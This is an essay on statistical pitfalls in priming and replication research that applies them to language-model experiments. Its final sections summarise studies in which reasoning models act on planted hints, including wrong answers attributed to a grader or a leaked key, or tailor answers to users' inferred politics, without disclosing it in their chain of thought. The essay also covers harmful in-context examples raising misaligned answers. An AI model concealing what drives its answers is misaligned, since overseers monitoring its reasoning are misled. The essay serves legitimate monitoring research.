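| A related word speeds up recognition of the next word | 0.06 |

If these estimates are right, a few words about old age affect walking nearly twice as strongly as liking eggs affects how often people eat egg salad. On Replication Index, Schimmack compares such effects with IQ, which has a standard deviation of about 15 points. On that scale, the walking effect would equal 16 points.

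The value of 0.06 in the last row comes from a study in which 80 people each completed 80 trials per condition. Pashler and colleagues concede that they don't know whether it is typical, so it isn't a strict limit for other kinds of priming. Their argument about causal steps is more persuasive. To walk more slowly, a student has to read the words and think of old people, connect old people with slowness, adjust a goal and act on it. Other influences also act at each step, so the effect should get weaker. In a simple chain of four links, each with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the first cause and the final outcome is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.13.

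*Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) recommends imagining how an effect varies between people before guessing its average. The old-age words supposedly slowed students by 13% on average. If only a third of the students responded, they must have slowed by about 39%, which an observer in the corridor could hardly have missed.

### Why significant estimates are too large

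In a small study, only a large estimate can reach significance. With *n* people in each of two groups, the smallest *d* that can do so is

critical *d* = *t* × √(2/*n*)

where *t* is a threshold of about 2 that depends slightly on the sample size. With 15 people per group, as in each of Bargh's walking studies, *t* is 2.05 and the critical *d* is 0.75. If the true *d* is 0.4, every significant estimate in the right direction is therefore nearly double the truth or more. Bargh's second study, with a *d* of 0.79, only just reached significance.

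The inflation shrinks as studies get larger. These figures assume a true *d* of 0.4:

| People per group | Critical *d* | Power | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.75 | 18% | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 33% | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 51% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 80% | 0.45 |

Publication bias alone can cause this, even if every researcher analyses the data as planned. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* suggests calculating the critical value when designing a study and asking whether an effect that large is plausible.

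Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, distinguish two ways a statistically significant result can mislead. A magnitude error (Type M) is an estimate that exaggerates the effect, and a sign error (Type S) is an estimate in the wrong direction. To calculate how likely these errors are, researchers first choose a plausible true effect using evidence from outside the study, because the study's own estimate is the number in doubt. They then work out what results the same study would give if they ran it many times.

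Gelman and Carlin apply this to a 2007 study of almost 3,000 parents. Among the most attractive parents, 56% of first children were girls, compared with 48% among the others, and the difference was significant (*p* = 0.015). But other research on the sex ratio at birth typically finds differences of around one percentage point, and a sample of 3,000, though large for psychology, is too small to measure those reliably. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from this study would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction. If it were a tenth of a point, a significant result would exaggerate it 77-fold on average and be almost as likely to point in the wrong direction as in the right one.

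Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, but sign errors become common only below about 10%. If old-age words have a true effect of *d* = 0.4, fewer than one in a hundred significant results from studies the size of Bargh's would have the wrong sign, so the main danger for priming is exaggeration.

Lakens (2025) criticizes these concepts in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*. He calls the sign error incoherent because it assumes that the true effect is never exactly zero, and would rather teach researchers about critical effect sizes. In a reply published with the post, Gelman defends both concepts as ways to understand what happens when people select results for significance. The dispute hardly matters for a reader of priming studies, since both agree that this selection inflates the estimates.

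### The most blatant version as a ceiling

Selection and luck can turn a *d* of 0.4 into 0.8 or 1, but some published effects are far larger. In 2013, Hasan and colleagues reported that people who played violent video games became more hostile over three days than people who played non-violent ones. By the third day, the groups differed by about 3.5 standard deviations, nearly twice the difference in height between Dutch men and women. A random person from the violent-game group would score higher on hostility than a random person from the other group about 99% of the time.

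In 2021, the psychologist Joe Hilgard proposed testing such claims with a maximal positive control, in which a researcher measures the same outcome after the most blatant version of the manipulation. The result serves as a rough ceiling for subtler versions. For the walking experiment, one could ask students to walk as if they were old. If that slowed them by less than 13%, it would be hard to believe that a few words in a puzzle had slowed them by 13%.

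Hilgard's control for the video-game study used a manipulation meant to be much stronger than the original. Its effect was large but only about half the size Hasan's team had reported, and Hilgard concluded that the original research probably contained a serious error. Hasan's team objected that Hilgard's participants had only watched a video of a little over two minutes, whereas theirs had played games on three days, so the effects could build up. They added that an exact replication would be a better test. The method's main weakness is that the control sets a ceiling only if it really is the stronger manipulation. But a control often costs much less than a replication, and it can show which results most need replicating.

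Such controls are especially easy with language models. A researcher studying how strongly training on number sequences can make a student model prefer owls can tell the same model to love owls and count how often it names them. That count is a less firm ceiling than the one for walking, because training may change a model more than an instruction does. If the student exceeded it, the next step would be to check the experiment rather than dismiss the result.

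### Rates, differences and odds ratios

Alignment researchers seldom report *d*. Their outcome is usually the share of answers that show some behaviour, and *d* can be misleading when it is calculated from repeated training runs, because runs of the same recipe may differ much less than people do. Suppose models trained with one recipe give harmful answers 12% of the time and models trained with another do so 10% of the time, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point across the runs of each recipe. Then *d* is 4, although the difference is only two percentage points.

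The simplest alternative is to give the absolute rates, such as 5% for the fine-tuned model and 1% for its control. Subtracting one from the other gives a difference of four percentage points. An odds ratio instead divides the odds of the behaviour in one model by the odds in the other:

odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

where *p*₁ is the rate in the fine-tuned model and *p*₀ the rate in the control.

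| Control | Fine-tuned | Difference in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 1.9 | 20 |
| 1% | 5% | 4 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 54% | 4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 90% | 40 | 9 |

*Propensity Inference* (2026) argues for odds ratios because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. That is a good reason to use them when studying what influences a model's behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how much harm results. The change in the first row of the table has the largest odds ratio, yet over a million conversations it would add 19,000 harmful answers, compared with 400,000 for the change in the last row.

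A near-zero baseline can make a ratio enormous. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) writes the simpler ratio of two rates as 1 + Δ/*p*₀, where *p*₀ is the baseline rate and Δ is the difference between the two. As *p*₀ approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit even if Δ stays the same. So does the odds ratio, which is infinite when the control has no harmful answers at all. A common fix is to add half an answer to each count, but the result then depends heavily on how many answers the researcher collected. For example, 20 harmful answers out of 100 against none out of 100 give an odds ratio of about 51, while 200 out of 1,000 against none out of 1,000 give about 501, even though the observed rates are the same.

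The best measure also depends on the mistakes the LLM judge makes. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a judge that missed many of the answers it was meant to flag but rarely flagged others. If such a judge catches only half of the cases, true rates of 1% and 5% appear as 0.5% and 2.5%. This halves the difference but barely changes the odds ratio, which goes from 5.2 to 5.1. If instead the judge catches every case but also flags 1% of the other answers, the rates appear as about 2% and 6%. The difference stays at about four points, but the odds ratio drops to 3.1.

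Since each measure can mislead, readers need the rates behind it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* divides each increase in misalignment by the largest increase possible, so a rise from 80% to 82% counts as much as one from 0% to 10%. It also reports the original models' rates and the unadjusted differences, so readers can check the effect of the adjustment.

### Five thousand answers from one training run

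The next thing to check is how many independent observations the rates come from. Even 5,000 answers from one fine-tuned model are evidence about only one training run.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, makes the same point about a simulated network. A million data packets from one run are "one experimental unit, observed a million times", and counting them as independent results is called pseudoreplication. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains that the right unit depends on the claim. It is the model in a comparison of models, and the prompt condition in a study of how different prompts affect one model. For a claim about what a training recipe does, it is the training run.

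Suppose a team fine-tunes four models on bad advice and four matched controls on good advice, using a different seed each time. It collects 5,000 answers from each model and counts the harmful ones.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | 2% | 4% | 9% | 17% | 8% |
| Good advice | 1% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

The wrong method pools the answers, as if there were 20,000 independent observations in each condition. The standard error of the difference is then

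√(0.08 × 0.92 / 20,000 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 20,000) = 0.0022

or 0.22 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.6 to 6.4 points, which looks like an extremely precise result.

The right method reduces each run to one number, its rate. The four rates have a standard deviation of 6.7 points for bad advice and 0.8 for good advice, so the standard error is

√(6.7² / 4 + 0.8² / 4) = 3.4 points

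With so few runs, the standard deviations are uncertain, so the multiplier has to be about 3.1 instead of 1.96. The interval is −4.5 to 16.5 points. The bad advice may well have an effect, but these runs can't establish its average size or even rule out zero.

Collecting more answers would hardly help. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

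design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of answers per run and *ρ* is the correlation between answers from the same run. For the bad-advice models, *ρ* is only about 0.06, but with 5,000 answers per run the design effect is about 300. The 20,000 answers therefore carry as much information about the recipe as 66 independent ones. If the team had collected just 200 answers per run, the interval would typically have been only about 4% wider.

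Even separate runs may share an input that affects the result. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) calculates its intervals over five training seeds, but all five students learned from the same teacher-generated dataset, so the intervals don't include the variation that a newly generated dataset would add.

### What error bars on evaluations cover

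Much of the recent guidance on error bars concerns a different source of uncertainty, the choice of test questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a sample from all the questions someone might have asked. Several answers to the same question are not independent, so the researcher should average them and calculate the standard error from the question averages. Related questions are not independent either, and the standard error should account for that. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

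The same problem arises in tests for misalignment, where a model is often asked the same few questions many times. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats each test prompt, with its paraphrases and all the answers to them, as one unit. For one of its measurements, treating every row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

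Miller also recommends asking both models the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. This is the within-subjects design again, with questions in place of people. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that two models typically have to differ by 11 points on a 164-question programming test for a significant result if the researcher compares only their overall scores. Pairing the questions and averaging several answers to each reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

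The usual formula for a confidence interval works badly with small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When a control gives no harmful answers, the formula produces an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly zero. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For no harmful answers out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%, so the control's true rate could still be one harmful answer in 30.

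None of these methods, applied to a single fine-tuned model, shows what another training run would produce. Corrections for grouped data are also imperfect when there are only a few groups. According to *GYROval*, the standard correction needs about 50 groups, and with 11 to 20 its false positive rate is 8 to 12% instead of 5%. With four or five training runs, it is safer to calculate one rate per run and use the larger multiplier, as in the example.

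### When a large effect is reassuring

Suppose the four models trained on bad advice had instead given harmful answers 17%, 19%, 21% and 23% of the time. With the same controls, the difference would be 18 points and the correct interval would run from about 14 to 22. Four runs would be enough because the effect would appear in every run and be large compared with the variation between runs.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, report both small effects and a large one. They fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy, until they found that changing only the seed could move the score by 7.7 points, more than any change to the data or method had. They estimate that confirming even the largest of those differences, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per method. The large effect was on the language of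 the reasoning. The original models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 test answers, while the fine-tuned ones reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. In all three runs of the seed test, the typical reasoning was entirely in Greek.

A single large result is much less reassuring, especially if a team tried several recipes and reports the best. Suppose a team trains one model on each of ten datasets, and each dataset raises the rate of harmful answers by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. The highest of the ten results will average about 11 points. Reporting that result exaggerates the effect just as selection for significance does, even if nobody calculates a *p*-value. A new run on the same dataset will usually show a smaller increase.

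Repeated runs don't show what caused the effect, so the matched control is needed too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos later trained one of their models further, rewarding correct answers, and the share of answers that ignored the required format fell from 24% to 2.5%. A control that received random rewards did not improve, so the extra training alone can't explain the change. A control can also reveal a faulty measure. If models fine-tuned on insecure code tend to answer ordinary questions with code, and the judge wrongly scores code as harmful, the effect will be large in every run, but models fine-tuned on secure code should show it too.

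## When a failed replication is blamed on conditions

An effect can look large and well controlled in one laboratory and then fail to appear in another. Defenders of the original finding often blame a moderator, some condition that the second team changed without realising that it mattered. Their argument goes like this:

1. The effect depends on conditions, such as who takes part, where and when.
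2. No replication reproduces every condition of the original study.
3. One of the changes may have removed the effect, so the failure is no evidence against the original finding.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps as a general point about experiments on people. The trouble is with the third.

Cesario (2014), in *Priming, Replication, and the Hardest Science*, argues that we should expect priming to be highly sensitive to the details of an experiment and to its participants. He thinks theories could eventually predict this variation. Until then, he considers other laboratories' failures to replicate uninformative and wants the original laboratory to repeat its own study before publishing. Cesario and Jonas, in *Replicability and Models of Priming*, add that replicators with the wrong explanation of an effect may change something essential that they believe is irrelevant.

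Stroebe and Strack (2014), in *Alleged Crisis and Illusion of Exact Replication*, argue that the same procedure can stop producing the mental state it was designed to produce. In a 1959 experiment, female students had to read obscene words aloud as an embarrassing initiation into a group. Students today might find this funny, in which case repeating the procedure exactly would no longer test the effect of embarrassment. Stroebe and Strack therefore consider a failed replication uninformative unless the team shows that its prime brought the intended idea to mind, for example by testing whether people recognised related words faster. They admit in a footnote that the original experiments also lacked such checks. By their own standard, nobody knows whether the original primes worked as intended either.

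### Bargh's replies to the Brussels experiment

Bargh used the moderator defence in March 2012, in a since-deleted blog post written after Doyen's team failed to reproduce his walking experiment. The science journalist Ed Yong (2012) checked Bargh's objections against the two articles in *A failed replication draws a scathing personal attack from a psychology professor*.

Bargh first objected that the team had told participants to "go straight down the hall when leaving". This would have drawn their attention to walking, and attention can disrupt an automatic process. But the words he quoted are not in the article, which says only that participants were "clearly directed to the end of the corridor". His own experimenter had told students that the elevator was down the hall, so the two instructions differed slightly at most.

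He also argued that the Brussels puzzles contained too many old-age words, so participants might have noticed the theme and resisted it. Each of the 30 puzzles had one. But Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996), in *Automaticity of Social Behavior*, list 28 such words for their own 30 puzzles, so the students in New York read about as many. Simons and Chabris (2023), in *Suspect primes*, say that only half of the original puzzles contained old-age words, which would mean that most of those had two, but the total would be the same. Yong adds that Bargh's own guide to priming methods predicted a stronger effect from more primes.

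Some evidence supports Bargh's suspicion that people noticed the old-age theme. When Doyen and colleagues asked participants to pick which of four pictured kinds of people the puzzles might have been about, those who had read the old-age words picked the old person more often than chance. Yet only four of these 60 people reported a connection with old people, and 96% of all participants saw no link between the puzzles and their walking. The 1996 study didn't include a picture test, so we can't tell whether its students were any less aware.

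Bargh's third objection was that Belgian students might not associate old age with slowness. Doyen's team had used a survey to help choose its words, but did not test whether the puzzles made people think of slowness. Stroebe and Strack press this point, which is fair but applies equally to the 1996 experiment. Bargh's team deliberately left out all words about slowness and relied on earlier research for the content of the stereotype.

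Doyen's group ran a further replication that addressed these objections, and it failed too. Bargh could instead have blamed the failure on a clear difference between the experiments. His experimenter left the room while students did the puzzles, whereas the experimenters in Brussels stayed. Perhaps people who feel watched resist a prime. Nearly any two experiments differ in some way that allows an explanation like this, so finding one after a failure proves little.

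### Missing effects published as discoveries

Bargh also replied that dozens of other studies supported him, but some of those closest to his own had not reproduced the basic difference between people given an old-age prime and people not given one. The effect sizes in the table come from Replication Index.

| Study | Old-age prime against control, *d* | Main result presented |
|---|---|---|
| Dijksterhuis and colleagues, 1998 | 0.25 and 0.29 | People walk faster after also thinking about one particular old person |
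| Hull and colleagues, 2002 | 0.57 and 0.54 | The prime works only on highly self-conscious people |
| Cesario and colleagues, 2006 | 0.23 | Priming with young people speeds walking up |
| Jefferis and Fazio, 2008 | −0.05 | The effect depends on the rule for when to stop an anagram task |
| N. Wyer, 2011 | 0.70 | The prime slows people down |

Only the 2011 study clearly reproduced the effect. In the 1998 experiments, participants did a judgement task between the prime and the walk. Dijksterhuis and colleagues called the weak result for ordinary old-age words "somewhat surprising" and suggested that the judgement task had removed most of the effect. Schimmack comments on Replication Index that an effect must be extraordinarily fragile if such an innocuous task can remove about three-quarters of it. But in the abstract of their article, *Seeing one thing and doing another* (1998), Dijksterhuis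 and colleagues begin by stating that stereotypes can produce matching behaviour and present their new result as an extension, so anyone who read only the abstract would have counted the article as support for Bargh.

A study can find a moderator without finding the basic effect because the evidence for a moderator is an interaction, a difference between two differences:

interaction = (primed − control, under condition A) − (primed − control, under condition B)

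Suppose old-age words slow self-conscious people by half a second and speed everyone else up by the same amount. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is zero, but the interaction, which is the difference between the two groups' effects, is a full second. Chance can easily produce a smaller version of this pattern. A team that runs ten independent tests of irrelevant conditions, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one significant interaction.

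These studies were too small to show that the basic effect was absent. The two from 2002 found fairly large differences, though they were not statistically significant. But Bargh was wrong to cite several of these studies later as support without mentioning that they had not reproduced his result. Even Stroebe and Strack, who defend him, call the 2006 study only a partial success because neither the old-age group nor the youth group differed significantly from the unprimed one.

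The search for moderators can continue after a large replication fails. A commenter on *Priming Effects Replicate Just Fine, Thanks* (2016), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, gives the example of "unconscious thought", the claim that people make better complex decisions when distracted from deliberating. A 2011 meta-analysis proposed various moderators. A large 2015 replication took them into account and found no effect, and a 2016 review then proposed new ones.

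### Why an unknown condition explains too much

Simons (2014), replying to Cesario and to Stroebe and Strack, points out that unknown conditions could explain an original success as well as a failed replication. If an unknown condition can make an effect disappear in Brussels, another could have made it appear in New York. The original laboratory can't settle this by repeating its own study, because the same unknown condition may still be present. Other laboratories differ in their staff, rooms and participants, so an effect that appears despite all these differences is unlikely to depend on one of them.

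The defence also asks the impossible of replicators, who would have to match every condition that might matter, and the list never ends. Simons suggests the phase of the moon, or how much corn the participants ate as children. Researchers could avoid this problem by limiting their claim to the students they tested, in those cubicles, on a rainy October afternoon. Nobody could then prove them wrong, but few people would care about the finding. The psychologist Rolf Zwaan (2014) makes fun of the same reasoning with a story about dice. One man rolls a 20, and another tries to replicate it and rolls an 11. The first man says that unknown factors must have differed and that his 20 is still an important scientific finding.

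When researchers say that a particular condition matters, Simons asks how they know. If they have evidence, they should have put it in the method section, where replicators could use it. If they are guessing, it would be a surprising coincidence if the original team got every important setting right, often in the only test it reported, while later teams kept getting them wrong.

*Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* (Kunert, 2016) also offers some evidence against the general claim that replications fail because effects depend on unknown conditions. If the claim were true, effects that the original team found with several different procedures should be less sensitive to small changes, and so more likely to replicate elsewhere. Kunert tested this prediction on psychological findings and found that such effects were no more likely to replicate.

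For social priming, a hidden moderator would have to explain why none of the 52 independent replications that Mac Giolla and colleagues found succeeded. Suppose each attempt had only a one-in-ten chance of meeting the right conditions and detecting the effect. The probability of 52 failures would then be

0.9⁵² = 0.004

or about one in 240. (Some of the attempts tested the same finding, so they were not fully independent and the true probability would be somewhat higher.) The condition would also have had to be present in most of the replications that involved an original author, since 12 of those 18 succeeded. And because the findings ranged over very different primes and outcomes, a single condition is unlikely to explain them all. Several unrelated ones would each have had to favour the original authors. Selective reporting explains the same pattern with much less coincidence.

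### What a legitimate defence looks like

Some effects do depend on conditions. Researchers can show this, but they need to name the condition before they see the replication's results. The organisers of registered replication reports make this easier by asking original authors how much a study's settings can vary before it no longer counts as a test of the effect. Zwaan (2013) welcomed this practice. If an author agrees in advance that the study can be run in a classroom, they can't easily blame the classroom for a failed replication.

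The team then has to vary the condition within one experiment and test the interaction. Finding a significant effect under one condition but not the other isn't enough. The best attempt at such a test in the walking literature came from sceptics, Doyen's team, who varied what the experimenters expected in their second experiment. The infrared sensors measured a significant slowdown of 0.43 seconds when the experimenters expected slow walking, and a non-significant one of 0.06 seconds when they expected fast walking. But the article's figures imply that the difference between these slowdowns, 0.37 seconds, has a *p*-value of about 0.08. The interaction was significant only for the stopwatch times, which the experimenters' expectations had distorted. So even this experiment gives only suggestive evidence that expectations changed the effect of the words on actual walking.

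Detecting an interaction takes a large sample because each of the four groups adds its own noise. If a prime has an effect of *d* = 0.4, a simple comparison needs about 200 people in total for 80% power. Showing that the effect is 0.4 under one condition and zero under another takes nearly 800.

Finally, other researchers have to be able to switch the effect on and off. Stroebe and Strack give an example from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act against their beliefs. In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith argued that people who are paid a little to say something they don't believe feel more of this discomfort than people who are paid a lot. According to Stroebe and Strack, others took a decade to reproduce the findings reliably. They succeeded once they realised that people had to feel free to refuse, and that the lie had to have bad consequences for someone.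 A defence should develop this way, with each proposed condition leading to a new experiment. But Simons says that the effect of any such condition must itself be replicated in large samples before we can rely on it.

Stroebe and Strack's proposal to check the prime could also become a proper test of behavioural priming. A team could first confirm that its words make people recognise "slow" more quickly, then measure walking speed. If recognition was faster but walking speed didn't change, the result couldn't be blamed on the prime failing to activate the idea.

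### Switching conditions in a language model

Much of this is easier with language models. Researchers can't retest the New York students of 1996 as they were then, but anyone with a model's weights can copy the model exactly and start every experiment from the same state. If a replication fails, the two teams can begin with the original setup, confirm that it still produces the effect, and then switch to the replicator's settings one at a time until the effect disappears.

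Suppose the original team used a LoRA rank of 8 and a system prompt, while the replicators used a rank of 64 and no system prompt. Subliminal learning reportedly depends on both settings. Testing all four combinations matters because changing either setting alone might leave the effect intact while changing both removes it. Five seeds per combination makes 20 training runs, which would be enough to detect a large interaction if runs with the same settings vary little. If they vary more, the team can add seeds.

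When experiments are easy to run, it is also easier to find a false moderator. A team that tries dozens of settings will probably find one where the effect seems to appear, just as a psychologist can by repeatedly dividing participants into subgroups. The team should treat the first such result as a hypothesis and repeat the experiment with new seeds and newly generated data.

However, outside researchers can't copy a model if the company keeps its weights private. They can use it only through the company's service, and once the company withdraws that version, they can't restore the original conditions. Fine-tuning through the service adds another problem, because the company may not disclose which weights it trains or exactly how. Betley's team, for example, had to fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI. If someone repeats such an experiment on an open model and doesn't find the effect, the cause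 could be the different model, the different training procedure, or a fluke in the original result. Outsiders can vary the procedure on the open model, but they can't confirm what the company did.

The original team can avoid much of this uncertainty by also showing the effect in a model whose weights anyone can download. Otherwise, once the first model is no longer available, the claim that the effect occurred in it becomes very hard to test.

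## Small cues in prompts

On average, adding a kind word, a promised tip or a threat to a prompt has little effect on how well a language model answers, although many people believe it helps. Planted hints and examples of how to answer can change a large share of a model's answers.

### Emotional appeals, tips and expert roles

In an influential early paper, *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) drew on psychological theories of motivation to write eleven phrases to add to a prompt, such as "This is very important to my career". Across 45 tasks and six models, they reported relative improvements of 8% on an easier set of tasks and 115% on a harder one.

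The average gain was much smaller. With the ordinary prompts for the easier tasks, the models scored 51.65% without a phrase and an average of 51.98% with one. The gain was about 2 points when the prompt also contained five worked examples. The two headline figures match the results for the best of the eleven phrases, which the team could identify only after seeing the scores. If the phrases did nothing and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of eleven would still beat the average by about 3 points. With the ordinary prompts, the best phrases scored 55.24%, 3.3 points above the average phrase.

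A low baseline also accounts for much of the 115% gain. That figure is the average of a 17% gain with human-written prompts and a 213% gain with automatically generated ones. The 213% gain was a rise from 2.39 to 7.47 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is expert performance.

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences expressing six emotions before questions from six benchmarks. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On school mathematics, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 94.97% without an emotional sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with one. Paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy more, to between 88.36% and 93.47%. Stronger wording, such as "extremely angry" instead of "angry", made little difference. The effects varied most on questions about social situations, but the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower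 another's.

These tests measured accuracy, so they don't rule out an effect on open-ended writing tasks. Li's team had 106 people assess GPT-4's answers to such tasks and reported an average improvement of 10.9%.

The Prompting Science Reports, from the Wharton School, test popular advice about prompts by asking each question many times. For *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave 198 very difficult science questions to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They asked each question 100 times with each wording, including "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question".

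GPT-4o answered the same number of questions correctly in all 100 attempts whether the team wrote "please" or gave an order. When the team counted questions answered correctly in most attempts, GPT-4o scored 4 points higher with the order, which was not a significant difference, and GPT-4o-mini scored 6.6 points higher with "please", which was significant. If politeness helped in general, its effect should not reverse between two such similar models. Later reports in the series tested offers of tips, threats and expert roles, and didn't find a dependable improvement in average accuracy either.

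### Why one question tried once misleads

Some individual questions show much larger differences than the averages do. On one question, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 percentage points between the polite and the commanding wording, and on another it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. Each gap is more than eight standard errors, which is too large to be a chance result of looking through 198 questions.

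That still doesn't show that politeness caused it, because the two wordings also differ in length and vocabulary, either of which may have affected GPT-4o's answer. To find out whether politeness matters for that question, a researcher would have to try many polite wordings and many rude ones.

Someone who tries a phrase once has even less evidence. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, whatever the wording. One user in four will see the model fail without the phrase and succeed with it. If those users recommend the phrase, it will soon seem to have plenty of support.

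More attempts reduce the random variation between answers, but they don't make one question representative of others. The formula for within-subjects experiments applies here too, with questions in place of people. If the phrase's true effect has a standard deviation of 15 points between questions, and each attempt succeeds about half the time, the standard error of the average effect is:

| Questions | Attempts per wording | Standard error |
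|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 72 points |
| 1 | 100 | 17 points |
| 198 | 1 | 5.1 points |
| 198 | 100 | 1.2 points |

A hundred attempts at one question therefore reveal less about a phrase's general effect than one attempt at each of 198 questions.

The swings on single questions could still be useful if someone could predict them. Zhao and colleagues trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, then tested it on new questions from five benchmarks. It did at least as well on all five as the six fixed emotions did on average. But a program that had only learned which emotion worked best overall would also beat that average, so comparing the program with the best fixed emotion would have been a harder test.

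### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading it, which works only if the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting hints in multiple-choice questions and checking whether the reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed the model's answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

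Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public and 498 questions. The hints all pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it in 20% to 45% of cases on average, depending on the model. This result needs no judge, since it only involves comparing the chosen letters. (Young asked each question just once without a hint, so a few of the switches may be chance.)

The rate at which the models acknowledged a hint is much less certain. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double the earlier one. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 changed answers in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The table compares the methods that were strictest and most lenient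 overall. In the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer. The most lenient used a keyword search, then a panel of three models for the unclear cases.

| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
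| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The problem is clearest with the professor's opinion, which the reasoning nearly always mentioned but often didn't present as a reason for the answer. It also matters which text the researcher reads. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Psychologists had the same difficulty with masked primes, because a weak test of awareness made their influence look more hidden than it was.

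More recent models also follow hints. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 60 science questions that each model could often answer correctly. A tag next to each question gave a wrong answer. The team measured how often a model chose that answer without acknowledging the tag, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer when there was no tag.

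The difference was positive for all eleven models, ranging from 3 points for two of them to 38 for GPT-5.5. Three points is about two questions in 60, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. But if hints had no effect, all eleven differences would be positive only about one time in 2,000.

The team also gave hints that the model had to work out, such as (*X* + *D*) mod 4, where each letter stands for a number. For most models, unacknowledged use of these hints fell close to the baseline. Emmons and colleagues had predicted this and found it in Gemini models. Their explanation was that a model that can't do the calculation in a single step has to write it down, where a reader can see it.

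A hint can also be information about the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models cues about a user's outlook, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. Some cues stated the preference in a summary, while others left the model to infer it from emails or browsing history. When an answer matched the preference, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring it if the cue was indirect, or if it came from a tool instead of the user's message.

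Answers matched the preference 43% to 58% of the time, but this doesn't establish how often the cue decided the answer. Each scenario appeared with both opposing preferences, so a model that ignored the cue could still match it up to half the time. The study is better evidence about what models disclose than about how strongly such cues influence them.

### The same advice as example or document

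In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most dramatic effect of a change in presentation. They put eight pieces of harmful advice, about either risky investments or extreme sports, in a prompt before a mostly unrelated question. In one version, the advice appeared as an assistant's answers to users, followed by an empty space for the next answer. In the other, it appeared as extracts from documents to consult.

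With the examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 32.4% of the time for finance and 33.8% for sports. With the documents, the rates were 0.7% and 1.0%. All four rates exclude incoherent answers. When those were counted as harmless, the difference between the examples and the documents was 30.0 percentage points for finance (95% confidence interval 19.8 to 41.1) and 31.6 for sports (22.0 to 41.6).

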